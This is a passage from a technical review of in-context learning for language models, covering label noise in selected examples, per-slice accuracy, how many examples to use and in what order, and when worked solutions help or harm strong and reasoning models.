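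On the product dataset with the most difficult pairs, 80% of which were corner cases, GPT-4o scored 87.9, 87.4 and 91.7 respectively. But similar examples can harm a weaker model. GPT-4o mini scored 57.9 on the same dataset with similar examples, 73.2 with random ones and 81.2 with none.

### When a hard example is only mislabelled

A model's answer can differ from an example's label because the example is hard or because the label is wrong. Methods that select the model's apparent errors therefore also select mislabelled examples. Suppose a pool for a yes-or-no task has 1,000 examples, 30 of them mislabelled, and the model gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right. Its answers differ from 97 correct labels and 27 wrong ones, so mislabelled examples make up 22% of its apparent errors but only 3% of the pool.

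The problem gets worse as models improve. If the model is right 98% of the time, its answers differ from about 19 correct labels and 29 wrong ones, so 60% of the apparent errors are labelling errors. For those examples, EdgeLM would present the model's correct answer as the "tempting" wrong one. Ranking by misconfidence is also risky, because a capable model will be confident about many of the examples that an annotator mislabelled through carelessness.

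The evidence on how much wrong labels harm performance is mixed. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports the same final performance with true labels, labels predicted by a model and shuffled labels. But Bodner found that wrong labels did the most damage where the answer was already uncertain. With 30% plausible wrong labels in the pool, Jev lost 15.5 points on inputs where its top probability without examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, and 5.3 points where it was higher. Wrong labels that all named one rival class lowered performance by 13.2 points more than wrong labels that named different classes. Near the boundary between two classes, the answer is likely to be uncertain and wrong labels are likely to name the same rival class.

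Automatically dropping the pool examples whose labels differed from the model's predictions didn't help in Bodner's tests, probably because this also removes informative hard cases. Checking a random 10% of the noisy pool recovered 0.7 points, and checking the 10% retrieved most often recovered 1.0.

A person should therefore check the stored errors before they go into prompts. In the first example above, that means reading 124 examples instead of 1,000. If the checker has the same doubt about the labels of many examples, the task definition probably needs another rule.

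### Should a prompt list edge cases?

Advice from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to conflict on edge cases. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) warns against filling a prompt with a "laundry list of edge cases" to cover every possible rule. It recommends "diverse, canonical examples" instead, on the grounds that models recall information less accurately as prompts get longer. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers, recommends examples that "cover edge cases" and vary enough to avoid unintended patterns.

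The two pieces of advice are partly compatible. In another version of the guide, Anthropic recommends three to five examples, so one or two could be edge cases without forming a long list. The 2025 article also advises starting with a minimal prompt and adding instructions and examples for the failures found in testing, many of which will be edge cases. Neither document gives measurements comparing the two approaches.

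Retrieval removes much of the conflict because an example takes up space only in prompts for inputs that resemble it. The online shop could store 500 difficult searches and show two or three at a time. Its fixed examples could then be typical ones, following the article's advice. Amazon's mixed prompts for shopping searches worked in a similar way.

Retrieval helps with an exception only if the relevant example scores as similar to the input. Suppose a search for a discontinued product should be labelled *help*. An example about a discontinued kettle may not be retrieved for a discontinued lamp, because the two searches share few words. A one-line rule in the instructions is more reliable when an exception depends on something the similarity score doesn't capture, or when the exception is too serious to miss even once.

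### Measuring accuracy by slice

To find out whether a prompt covers corner cases, a team can report accuracy separately for slices, which are groups of test cases with something in common. Overall accuracy is the average over slices, weighted by size:

overall accuracy = Σ over slices of (share of cases) × (accuracy on the slice).

A small group of inputs has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose 5% of the shop's searches are about gift cards. Prompt A is right on 95% of other searches and 60% of gift-card searches, and prompt B is right on 94% and 80%. Their overall accuracies are 93.25% and 93.3%, although B makes half as many errors on gift-card searches.

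In Bodner's results, a combination of local classifiers and one call to Jev without examples was only 0.7 points less accurate than a prompt with retrieved examples. But average recall on the worst class was 29.7% with the combination and 42.8% with the prompt.

There are several useful ways to define slices:

- By label, which shows whether the prompt neglects a class.
- By a known difficulty, such as record pairs that differ in one field.
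- By the labels of the nearest neighbours. The slice where they all share a wrong label shows how often the model can resist them.
- By difficulty for the model, such as whether it answers correctly without examples.

Wang and colleagues used the last approach for DiSP, basing difficulty levels on how often random examples lead to the right answer. Accuracy was high on the inputs that their classifier predicted to be easiest and dropped sharply at the two hardest levels. The definition of "easy" also affects how to interpret results on such a slice. Without examples, the model kept about 99% of its accuracy on the easiest inputs for film reviews with two labels, but only about 70 to 85% on two tasks with more labels. Many of the easiest inputs in those two tasks were therefore easy only with examples in the prompt.

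Each slice needs enough cases to give a reliable estimate, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 50 cases has a standard error of 5.7 points. Bodner estimates that comparing two designs on 100 to 200 cases ranks them correctly 79 to 97% of the time when the difference is large, but only 56 to 64% when small. It also helps to choose the slices before looking at the results, because one or two slices in twenty will often show a large difference by chance.

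If corner cases are too rare in a random test set, the team can collect extra ones. It should then weight each slice by its share of real inputs when calculating overall accuracy, because the enlarged test set overrepresents corner cases.

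## The number and order of examples

Adding examples to a prompt usually raises accuracy quickly at first and then more slowly, until it levels off or even falls. The first few examples show the format and some of the labels, while later ones increasingly repeat what the prompt already contains.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured this curve on five datasets of short questions and requests, with up to 2,000 examples per prompt. They mainly used versions of Llama-2-7B extended to accept long prompts. With the version that accepts the longest prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. The table gives more of that version's results, and its last two columns show accuracy with the longest prompts.

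| Task | Labels | Examples needed for 95% of the best accuracy | Random examples | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, broad | 6 | 75 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| Question types, fine | 50 | 500 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| Assistant requests | 68 | 500 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Bank questions | 77 | 750 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Requests on many topics | 151 | 1,000 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

A task with many labels needs a longer prompt partly because a small random set of examples leaves most labels out. If K labels are equally common, n random examples cover about 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ of them. For 151 labels, that is 6% with 10 examples, 49% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half of the 151 labels, the model reached the 95% mark at 23% of the longest prompt's length instead of 50%. Halving the labels had no such effect on two of the other datasets, so the number of labels is only part of the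 explanation.

Stronger models may need fewer examples. On the task with 151 labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off fairly early, and part of their gain came from inventing fewer labels. The effect of adding examples also depends on the type of task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2025) found in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* that more examples improved classification and summarisation, but found no clear trend for translation and reasoning.

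### Over-prompting

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, use the term "over-prompting" for a fall in performance caused by too many examples. In one task, their models classified software requirements as functional (what a program must do) or non-functional (such as how fast or secure it must be). In another, the models sorted requirements into 12 finer classes. The prompts held 0 to 160 examples, taken one from each class in turn and chosen at random, by embedding similarity or by TF-IDF similarity. On the two-class task, TF-IDF worked best for almost every model. The table shows how performance changed as the number of TF-IDF examples grew.

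| Model | Two classes (PURE dataset) | 12 classes (PROMISE dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo | Peak at about 5 to 20 examples, then a slow decline | No significant drop |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Plateau | Still improving from 120 to 160 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Peak at about 5 to 20 examples, then a slow decline | Steep decline |
| Mistral-7B | Improvement throughout | Steady overall, but a rise and fall when all classes count equally |
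| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Decline from the start | Steep decline, especially beyond 80 |

The requirements average about 20 words, so even 160 of them come to only a little more than 3,000 words, which all seven models accept. The selection method may have contributed to the decline, because each round adds examples less similar to the input than the ones before, and the most useful examples make up a shrinking share of the prompt.

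The turning point also depends on how familiar the labels are. Tang and colleagues relabelled PROMISE to follow the latest version of an industry standard, and all the models then peaked with fewer examples. They suggest that the new labels better match what the models learned in training. But the new version has nine classes instead of twelve, which could also reduce the number of examples needed.

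The test set for these curves was a fifth of PROMISE's 625 requirements, or 125 cases. An accuracy near 90% on that many cases has a standard error of 2.7 points, so small dips could be chance. The two-class decline was clearer on PURE, which has 6,118 labelled sentences, so the whole effect is unlikely to be chance.

Other experiments found similar declines. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on judging whether a sentence answers a question. Its accuracy rose from 20.3% with no examples to 54.1% with eight and 78.0% with 256, then fell to 76.8% with 512 and 66.7% with 1,024. Guessing would score about 50%, so without examples the model must often have answered in the wrong format, and much of the early rise probably came from learning the right one. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that two versions of Gemini 2.0 levelled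 off at around 10 examples on algebra tasks and mostly got worse beyond 50.

Adding examples can eventually lower performance even in models that accept very long prompts. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, found that performance generally began to fall once the prompt filled more than a quarter of the context window, or about 500,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They repeated examples to reach such lengths when a dataset ran out, so the fall might be smaller with new ones.

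In contrast, Bertsch and colleagues found no significant fall on any of their classification datasets. They allowed only valid labels as answers, which rules out errors like those of LLaMA-3.2-3B, which often gave one requirement several classes. Four of their five tasks also had at least 50 labels, so more examples kept adding information. The online shop has three labels and could reasonably test 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples and expect one of these numbers to be the best, while a bank with 77 kinds of question has good reason to try hundreds.

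### Why the thousandth neighbour is hardly a neighbour

Retrieval's lead over random selection shrinks as the number of examples grows. On the bank questions, Bertsch and colleagues found that BM25 beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500. BM25 and a retriever that compares words by their embeddings did equally well in long prompts, although each had been clearly better on some datasets in short ones.

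The size of the pool explains much of this. The pool has 10,003 bank questions, or about 130 per label. The ten nearest neighbours of a test input can all have the right label, but at least nine in ten of the 1,500 nearest must have a different one. BM25 can also run out of examples that share a word with the input, not counting common words such as "the". When it did, Bertsch and colleagues filled the remaining places at random.

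A larger random set includes more of an input's nearest neighbours. On average, 1,500 random bank questions include 1.5 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. For the question types, 2,000 random examples are 37% of the pool, so they include an average of 3.7 of the ten nearest.

In a long prompt, the model can find the relevant examples itself. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by restricting which examples the model could relate to each other while processing the prompt. When it could relate the examples in each block of 50 only to one another, the two preceding blocks and the first block, it kept about 95% of its accuracy. They conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model looks up relevant examples. If it were working out a more precise rule from the whole set, cutting most of the links between examples should have lowered its accuracy more.

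### Random examples in long-context models

Baek and colleagues tested whether the choice of examples still matters for models that accept very long prompts. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets for translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. With 64 examples per prompt, they compared random examples with the most similar examples, one example per k-means cluster, only difficult examples, and examples sorted from easy to difficult.

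Only 18 of the 216 comparisons (8%) showed a statistically significant gain over random examples, and chance would produce a few of those. However, 13 of the 18 were among the 60 classification comparisons, where k-means had a significant gain in six of 15 cases. A non-significant result doesn't prove that two methods are equal, especially when each translation and summarisation test had only three runs. The results are therefore strong evidence against expecting much from selection in translation and summarisation, but weaker evidence against it in classification.

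Baek and colleagues suggest that a random set of 64 examples already covers the data. In almost every dataset, such a set spanned over 80% of the volume that the full dataset occupies in embedding space. This helps explain why selecting for diversity adds little. It is a weaker explanation of why selecting for similarity adds little, because volume measures how far the examples spread out, not how close any of them is to a particular input.

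Gemini 1.5 Pro improved more when examples were added than when they were carefully chosen. The model wrote 3,000 new examples for each task and rated them, and the prompt combined the better half with the real examples. Its average score rose from 55.3 to 57.1 in translation, from 65.0 to 69.6 in reasoning and from 53.9 to 56.0 in classification. Without the quality check, each gain shrank by more than half, and the synthetic examples alone did worse than the real ones alone.

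### Better fixed sets for long prompts

Random sets are not the best possible fixed sets, as Zhang, Li and colleagues showed. Their method, gradient matching, looks for a small set that would train a model in the same direction as the whole pool:

1. Place a few adjustable embeddings before the input of a small model, such as Qwen2.5-3B, and train only these embeddings on the pool.
2. At the start and after each pass through the pool, record every example's gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the example would change the embeddings.
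3. Calculate the average gradient of the whole pool.
4. Build the set one example at a time, always adding the one that brings the set's average gradient closest to the pool's.
5. Make up to 32 swaps between chosen and unchosen examples, as long as each one brings the averages closer.

Suppose gradients have only two entries and the pool's average is (2, 1). The candidates are A at (4, 0), B at (0, 2) and C at (3, 1). Step 4 picks C, which is closest to the pool's average on its own, and then B, which gives an average of (1.5, 1.5). Step 5 replaces C with A, and the average of A and B is (2, 1). The method can therefore choose two examples whose gradients are each far from the pool's average but whose combined average is close to it.

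Zhang, Li and colleagues tested prompts of 4 to 128 examples on nine datasets. The average gain over random selection was about 4% on Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and about 2% on five commercial models, including GPT-4o mini.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models*, instead score each example by how well random sets that contain it perform, much as Chang and Jia did. With 50 or more examples per set, running the language model on many sets is expensive. Their method therefore uses state-space models, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size:

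h(t) = A h(t − 1) + B x(t).

Here x(t) is the embedding of token t, h(t) is the summary after that token, and A and B are matrices. Unlike with attention, the computation grows only linearly with the length of the text. The method converts the final summary into keys and values for a few stand-in tokens, and the language model uses these in place of the full examples. In tests, the model's output scores differed from those with the full prompt by less than 0.7%.

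Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report up to 14.2 times less computation than other selection methods and 6.48% higher accuracy. But their method ranks examples individually and takes the highest-scoring ones, so it can choose redundant ones. Gradient matching is less likely to do this because it evaluates the set as a whole.

### Faster retrieval and a variable number of examples

*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DBSA, a method that aims to keep the benefit of retrieval without processing every retrieved example from scratch. DBSA divides the pool into random blocks of 50 examples and stores each block's keys and values in advance. Attention between blocks follows the same pattern as in the experiment by Bertsch and colleagues. For a new input, BM25 retrieves 30% of the pool in whole blocks, and the model uses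 their stored keys and values.

With 2,400 to 3,450 examples in the pool, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90% accuracy over five datasets with DBSA, and 91% with either the whole pool in a cached prompt or individually retrieved examples. DBSA was about 19 times as fast per input as processing retrieved examples afresh, but it took only 12% less time than the cached prompt. Its main practical advantage over the cached prompt may be that a team can add a new block without reprocessing the old ones. The stored keys and values take up about 11 GB.

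Accuracy depends heavily on the links between blocks. In a test with Llama-2-7B, it averaged 84% when every example could attend to all earlier ones, 82% with DBSA's pattern, and 9% when each block could attend only to itself.

AdapShot, the method of Ou and colleagues, also reuses stored keys and values but varies the number of examples with the input. It ranks the pool by how much attention the input pays to each example and adds examples in batches. After each batch, it asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer. If p is the probability of "yes", the uncertainty of the reply is its entropy,

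H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

AdapShot stops adding examples when H falls below a threshold. As written, this rule is flawed because entropy measures how definite the reply is, not whether it is "yes". With natural logarithms, H is 0.20 both when p is 0.95 and when p is 0.05. The method would therefore stop even if the reply was almost certain to be "no", meaning that more examples were needed. A threshold on p would avoid this.

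In tests by Ou and colleagues, AdapShot averaged 63.1% over ten combinations of model and dataset, compared with 53.1% for DBSA, and on Qwen2.5-7B it was 4.6 times as fast. But on judging whether a sentence answers a question, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 51.2% with AdapShot, which is close to guessing, and 61.9% with DBSA. The two methods also differ in how they choose and store examples, so the results don't show how much of AdapShot's ten-point average lead comes from varying the number of examples.

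The result is partly puzzling because AdapShot processes each stored example in isolation, an arrangement that reduced accuracy to 9% in tests by Xiao and colleagues. Explaining the difference would require testing both methods with the same model and data.

### The last example and the commonest label

Early work found that the order of examples could greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-3's accuracy could change by tens of percentage points when only the order changed. The model tended to repeat the label of the last example (recency bias) and the most common label in the prompt (majority-label bias). *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that performance could range from close to the best results of the time to close to guessing, depending on the order.

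Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which corrects for the model's bias with a given prompt. The method replaces the test input with a meaningless text such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. It then divides the label probabilities for real inputs by these values. Suppose the shop's prompt gives *product* 0.50, *browse* 0.30 and *help* 0.20 for "N/A". For "gift card balance", it gives 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33, so the uncorrected answer is *product*. After division, the scores are 0.84, 0.83 and 1.65, so the answer becomes *help*.

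Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tried the correction on 279 tasks and found that it helped little or not at all and often harmed instruction-tuned models. Their own version estimates the bias from the examples in the prompt. It removes one example at a time, has the model label it using the others, and averages the probabilities for each true label before averaging across labels. With 8 or 16 examples, this worked much better than calibration with meaningless text.

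Reif and Schwartz also found that unequal numbers of each label harm performance less than earlier work suggested. They gave Llama-2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters eight examples for each of 197 two-label tasks. Performance hardly changed when the labels were split five to three or six to two, and dropped only when one label had a single example or none. Liu's experiments with missing labels fit this pattern.

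Some tasks are more sensitive to the balance of labels among the examples. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that take both images and text on detecting malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs. The share of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples in the prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B judged whether answers about videos were correct, and the balance of "yes" and "no" examples shifted its verdicts more in one direction than the other. Models may rely more on label frequencies when the input is hard to interpret, though neither study establishes this.

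*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes majority-label bias to attention weights that are too low at the positions of the rarer label. Increasing those weights reduced the bias. A user who can only change the prompt can get some of the same effect by including at least two examples of every label.

### Does order still matter?

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of example order and selection on 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano. For each task, the study tested ten random sets of examples, each in ten orders. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across sets in the same order. For GPT-5-nano, order had the larger effect, at 2.3 points against 2.0 for selection. In tasks with free-text answers, changing the set had about a 46% larger effect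 than changing the order.

These figures compare random orders with random sets, not with retrieved examples. In short prompts, choosing between random and retrieved examples often makes a much larger difference than order does. Part of the variation is due to chance. If, for any two equally good orders, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the 500 test inputs, the orders' accuracies will still vary with a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

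The rest of the effect seems to be real, because good orders also worked on new inputs from the same task. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on a separate labelled set and used the best one on the test set. In classification, the chosen order reached 99% of the accuracy of the best order chosen with hindsight. About 250 labelled inputs were enough to find a good order. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so each task needs its own search.

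Random changes of order matter less in long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. However, sorting 1,169 examples of the 151 kinds of request by label reduced accuracy by 25.7 points. A pool exported from a database may well be sorted by label, so it needs shuffling before it goes into a prompt.

### Where to put the local examples

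Caching is already a reason to place local examples after the global ones, just before the test input. The evidence on order gives no strong reason to do otherwise. If a model has a recency bias, it will give the most weight to the examples most relevant to the input.

The order within the local group matters little in long prompts. Baek and colleagues found average classification scores of 53.9 with the most similar examples last, 53.4 with them first and 53.9 in random order. Bertsch and colleagues also found no significant difference between ordering the retrieved examples by relevance and shuffling them.

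Short prompts need more care, because the last few examples may all have the same label. The model could then favour that label both because it is common and because it came last. For "gift card balance", it would be risky to end the prompt with three *product* examples about gift cards, even if the global examples cover *help*. Alternating the labels of the local examples reduces this risk without changing which examples the prompt contains.

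A team can check whether order affects its model's accuracy by running the tuning inputs twice, once with the nearest local example last and once with the local examples reversed. If accuracy is about the same, it can keep whichever order is simpler. The inputs whose answers change are also worth reading, since they show where the model's decision depends on the order of the examples.

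## Strong and reasoning models: when examples help, add nothing or do harm

Many of the experiments above used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model can do more without examples, so examples add less. Their value also depends on their purpose. Some examples show a model how to reason through a problem, which recent models can usually do unaided. Others show which answer, format or standard the user wants. For example, no model can tell from the class name *help* whether a particular shop puts gift-card balances in that class.

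### Worked solutions and the format of the answer

For reasoning tasks, an example usually includes a worked solution, or chain of thought, between the question and the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such examples still help with mathematics, using GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The models were mainly recent versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with up to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step.

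On GSM8K, prompts without examples scored highest once Cheng and colleagues corrected the standard scoring program. The program had taken the last number in the reply as the answer, but models without examples often marked their answer in a different way. Examples had therefore seemed to help, mainly because they taught the models to end their replies as the program expected. Some of this apparent benefit remained even when "xxx" replaced the questions and solutions, as long as the phrase "So the answer is" was kept.

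They then chose eight examples in seven ways, including random selection, nearest neighbours, MMR and a determinantal point process. With correct scoring, most of these prompts did no better than a prompt without examples. Changing the number of examples occasionally raised scores by about 0.2 points. Solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than the usual ones but rarely beat a prompt without examples. Older or very small models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, gained substantially from examples, which helps explain why earlier research found worked solutions so useful.

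Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their error counts suggest otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Adding the examples therefore corrected 92 answers and introduced 91 new errors. Any change to a prompt can have this effect, so it doesn't show that the model learned from the solutions. The difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point, so the test could easily have missed a true gain or loss of a point.

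### Guidance and distraction

Worked solutions did more harm in tests by Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, 2026). They gave three models 1 to 16 random examples from GSM8K and averaged the results over ten runs. One of the models, Mathstral, had extra training in mathematics. The table shows the best accuracy across all numbers of examples. The models wrote the solutions in the last column themselves, after the phrase "Let's think step by step".

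| Model | No examples | No examples, with the phrase | Solutions from the dataset | The model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Solutions from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by 9.6 points and Qwen's by 1.0. The paper's text describes a gap of about five points for Qwen because it leaves out the best score in the paper's table. Llama gained 13.0 points from the dataset's solutions, but 14.1 from the phrase alone.

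Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model towards step-by-step reasoning, but they also distract it by making it adopt an unfamiliar style, follow a format and take account of unrelated problems. As models learn to reason without prompting, the guidance loses its value but the distraction remains. The results in the last column fit this explanation, because a model's own solutions require no change of style. The dataset's short solutions may also have led Mathstral to reason too briefly, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

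The scoring method mattered here too. With one example from the dataset, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer format, but 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to restate its answer as a number. With 16 examples, the scores were 81.1% and 84.5% respectively. The first method suggests a large gain from adding examples, even though the solutions became slightly less accurate.

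### Reasoning models misled by similar problems

None of these three models is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. The examples were similar problems retrieved with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so they were relevant and of high quality. All five models did worse with them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

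In one AIME problem, people sit in a row of 16 chairs and nobody may have neighbours on both sides, so two people may sit side by side but three may not. The retrieved example had a rule against adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied that rule to the chairs.

The paper's other illustration is less convincing, because the conclusion it presents as a mistake copied from an example is correct. The task is to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. Since the total is even, the difference must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four digits that add up to 29, but the largest four add up to only 26.

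To prevent copying, Wang, Liang and colleagues keep the worked solution out of the prompt that produces the answer:

1. The model compares the example's question with the new one and lists the similarities and differences.
2. Using this comparison and the example's solution, it writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new question with only these notes in the prompt.

With this method, GPT-4.1 rose from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME 2025, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, gained 2.7 points. The test has only 30 problems, so even the larger gain is about four problems. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 12.0 points with a version of the method that includes an optional step in which the model revises its reasoning. The method requires several model calls per question.

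In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about ordinary worked solutions. Five worked solutions raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 10.0% to 43.3%. But the starting score is suspicious, because the 8-billion-parameter version scored 36.7% without examples. The larger model also averaged 414 self-corrections per problem without examples, which suggests that it was stuck in loops. The 8-billion-parameter version's scores without examples were much more plausible, and worked solutions made it worse on four of six datasets, with its AIME score falling to 23.3%. The gains for the other models probably show mostly that examples can repair a bad set-up.

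### From a few worked solutions to many

Longer prompts may help a reasoning model enough to outweigh the distraction. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with 16 to 128 worked solutions on geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels. Adding examples had unstable effects on non-reasoning models and could make even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 worse. Reasoning models mostly improved. On geometry, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning per problem.

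These tests have no scores without examples, so they show that 128 examples can beat 16, but not that 128 beat none. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, also gained less than the others. On geometry, it scored 76.0% with 16 examples and 75.8% with 128. On the detective questions, its score rose from 80.5% to 85.7%.

To test whether models learn from the steps in the solutions, Chung and colleagues replaced every solution with the one from the first example, keeping the questions and final answers. With 128 examples, this lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-14B. They conclude that the models learn procedures from the examples. But going from 16 to 128 examples still improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 8.1 points with the wrong solutions, compared with 9.4 with the right ones, so most of that gain must come from something other than the steps in the right solutions.

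Retrieving similar questions did worse than using an ordinary set or even the least similar questions, as one might expect from GraphIC's hiking problem. In one case, the test question required the height of a right-angled triangle, but the retrieved example relied on a special property of triangles with a 60-degree angle. Solutions written by the model worked better than the dataset's. With 128 examples on number theory, Qwen3-14B scored 94.4% with its own solutions and 91.2% with the dataset's.

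Order also mattered more than in classification. Chung and colleagues' method, CDS, treats the embeddings of the examples as points on a path and looks for an order with few sharp turns. The turn at each example is

θ = arccos[ (v · w) / (|v| |w|) ],

where v is the step from the previous example to this one and w is the step to the next. A straight path has θ = 0. CDS keeps consecutive examples close together while making the turns small. With 64 examples, it raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128, the gain on either mathematics task was at most 0.8 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B, which is surprising because random orders differed more in longer prompts.

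### BRIDGE: choosing a few examples to write many

BRIDGE, from Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, combines selection by measured effect with solutions in the model's own style:

1. The model solves every labelled input. Solutions that reach the right answer become the pool.
2. The method tests 32 sets of examples from the pool. The first 16 are random. After that, a statistical model uses the results so far to suggest promising sets, with a preference for small ones.
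3. With the best set in the prompt, the model solves all the labelled inputs again, and the correct solutions form a new and larger prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new solutions as the pool.

Wan and colleagues tried this on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles and arithmetic, with 75 labelled inputs for each task. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 74.1% when the prompt contained all 75 inputs with the model's first solutions, right or wrong. It averaged 79.6% with only the correct solutions, 82.4% after two rounds of rewriting without selection, and 87.1% after two rounds of BRIDGE. Nearly half of BRIDGE's 7.5-point lead over using only the correct first solutions came from two tasks, tracking objects as they change places and closing sequences of brackets.

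Testing alone takes about 2,400 model answers per round, since the 75 labelled inputs also serve as the validation set. Wan and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and every prompt in their main comparison includes examples.

Worked solutions are therefore most likely to help a model that can't find the method unaided, or one given solutions that are in its own style and were chosen by testing. They are unlikely to teach a model a skill it lacks entirely. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model only on text suitable for American elementary schools. Examples helped the model use what it already knew but didn't enable it to handle more advanced material.

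### Rules and standards the model can't know

When a task follows a private rule, a model may be capable of every step and still not know which steps the user wants. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested models on an invented rule, using fruit names as points on a graph and asking for the point two steps to the right. When allowed little or no reasoning, three commercial models improved substantially as examples were added, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 examples.

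Examples can also correct a bias learned in training. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 examples helped models that accept images follow the task instead of giving their usual answer. Turning on reasoning gave no consistent extra benefit.

Grading scales show particularly well the difference between a model's ability and its knowledge of a standard. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked five open models to assign texts to school grades, age groups or levels for language learners, using prompts that described every level. The table shows F1 multiplied by 100 for Gemma-3-27B, which answered without reasoning first. The last column gives the score of the best classifier trained on each collection.

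| Texts | Levels | No examples | 1 per level | 2 per level | 3 per level | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, US school grades | 11 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 81.0 |
| Articles for learners of English | 3 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 78.9 |
| Slovene textbooks | 13 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| Texts by readers' age | 5 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 85.8 |

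Without examples, Gemma ranked the news articles by difficulty very well. The correlation between its ranking and the correct one was 0.81. Yet it gave hardly any of them the right grade. It knew which texts were harder, but not where this particular scale drew its lines. Examples helped with that, although the model remained far behind trained classifiers. (The comparison is inexact because the classifiers' scores cover the full collections, while Gemma's come from samples with nearly equal numbers of texts per level.)

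Examples improved ranking less for models that reasoned before answering. The first example per level raised the correlation by an average of 0.080 for models that answered directly and 0.016 for reasoning models. The two gains were much closer for exact grades. The 0.016 figure is uncertain, because when Thieffry and Martinc ran one reasoning model twice on the same texts with one example per level, 23% of its answers changed and the correlation differed by 0.122 between runs.

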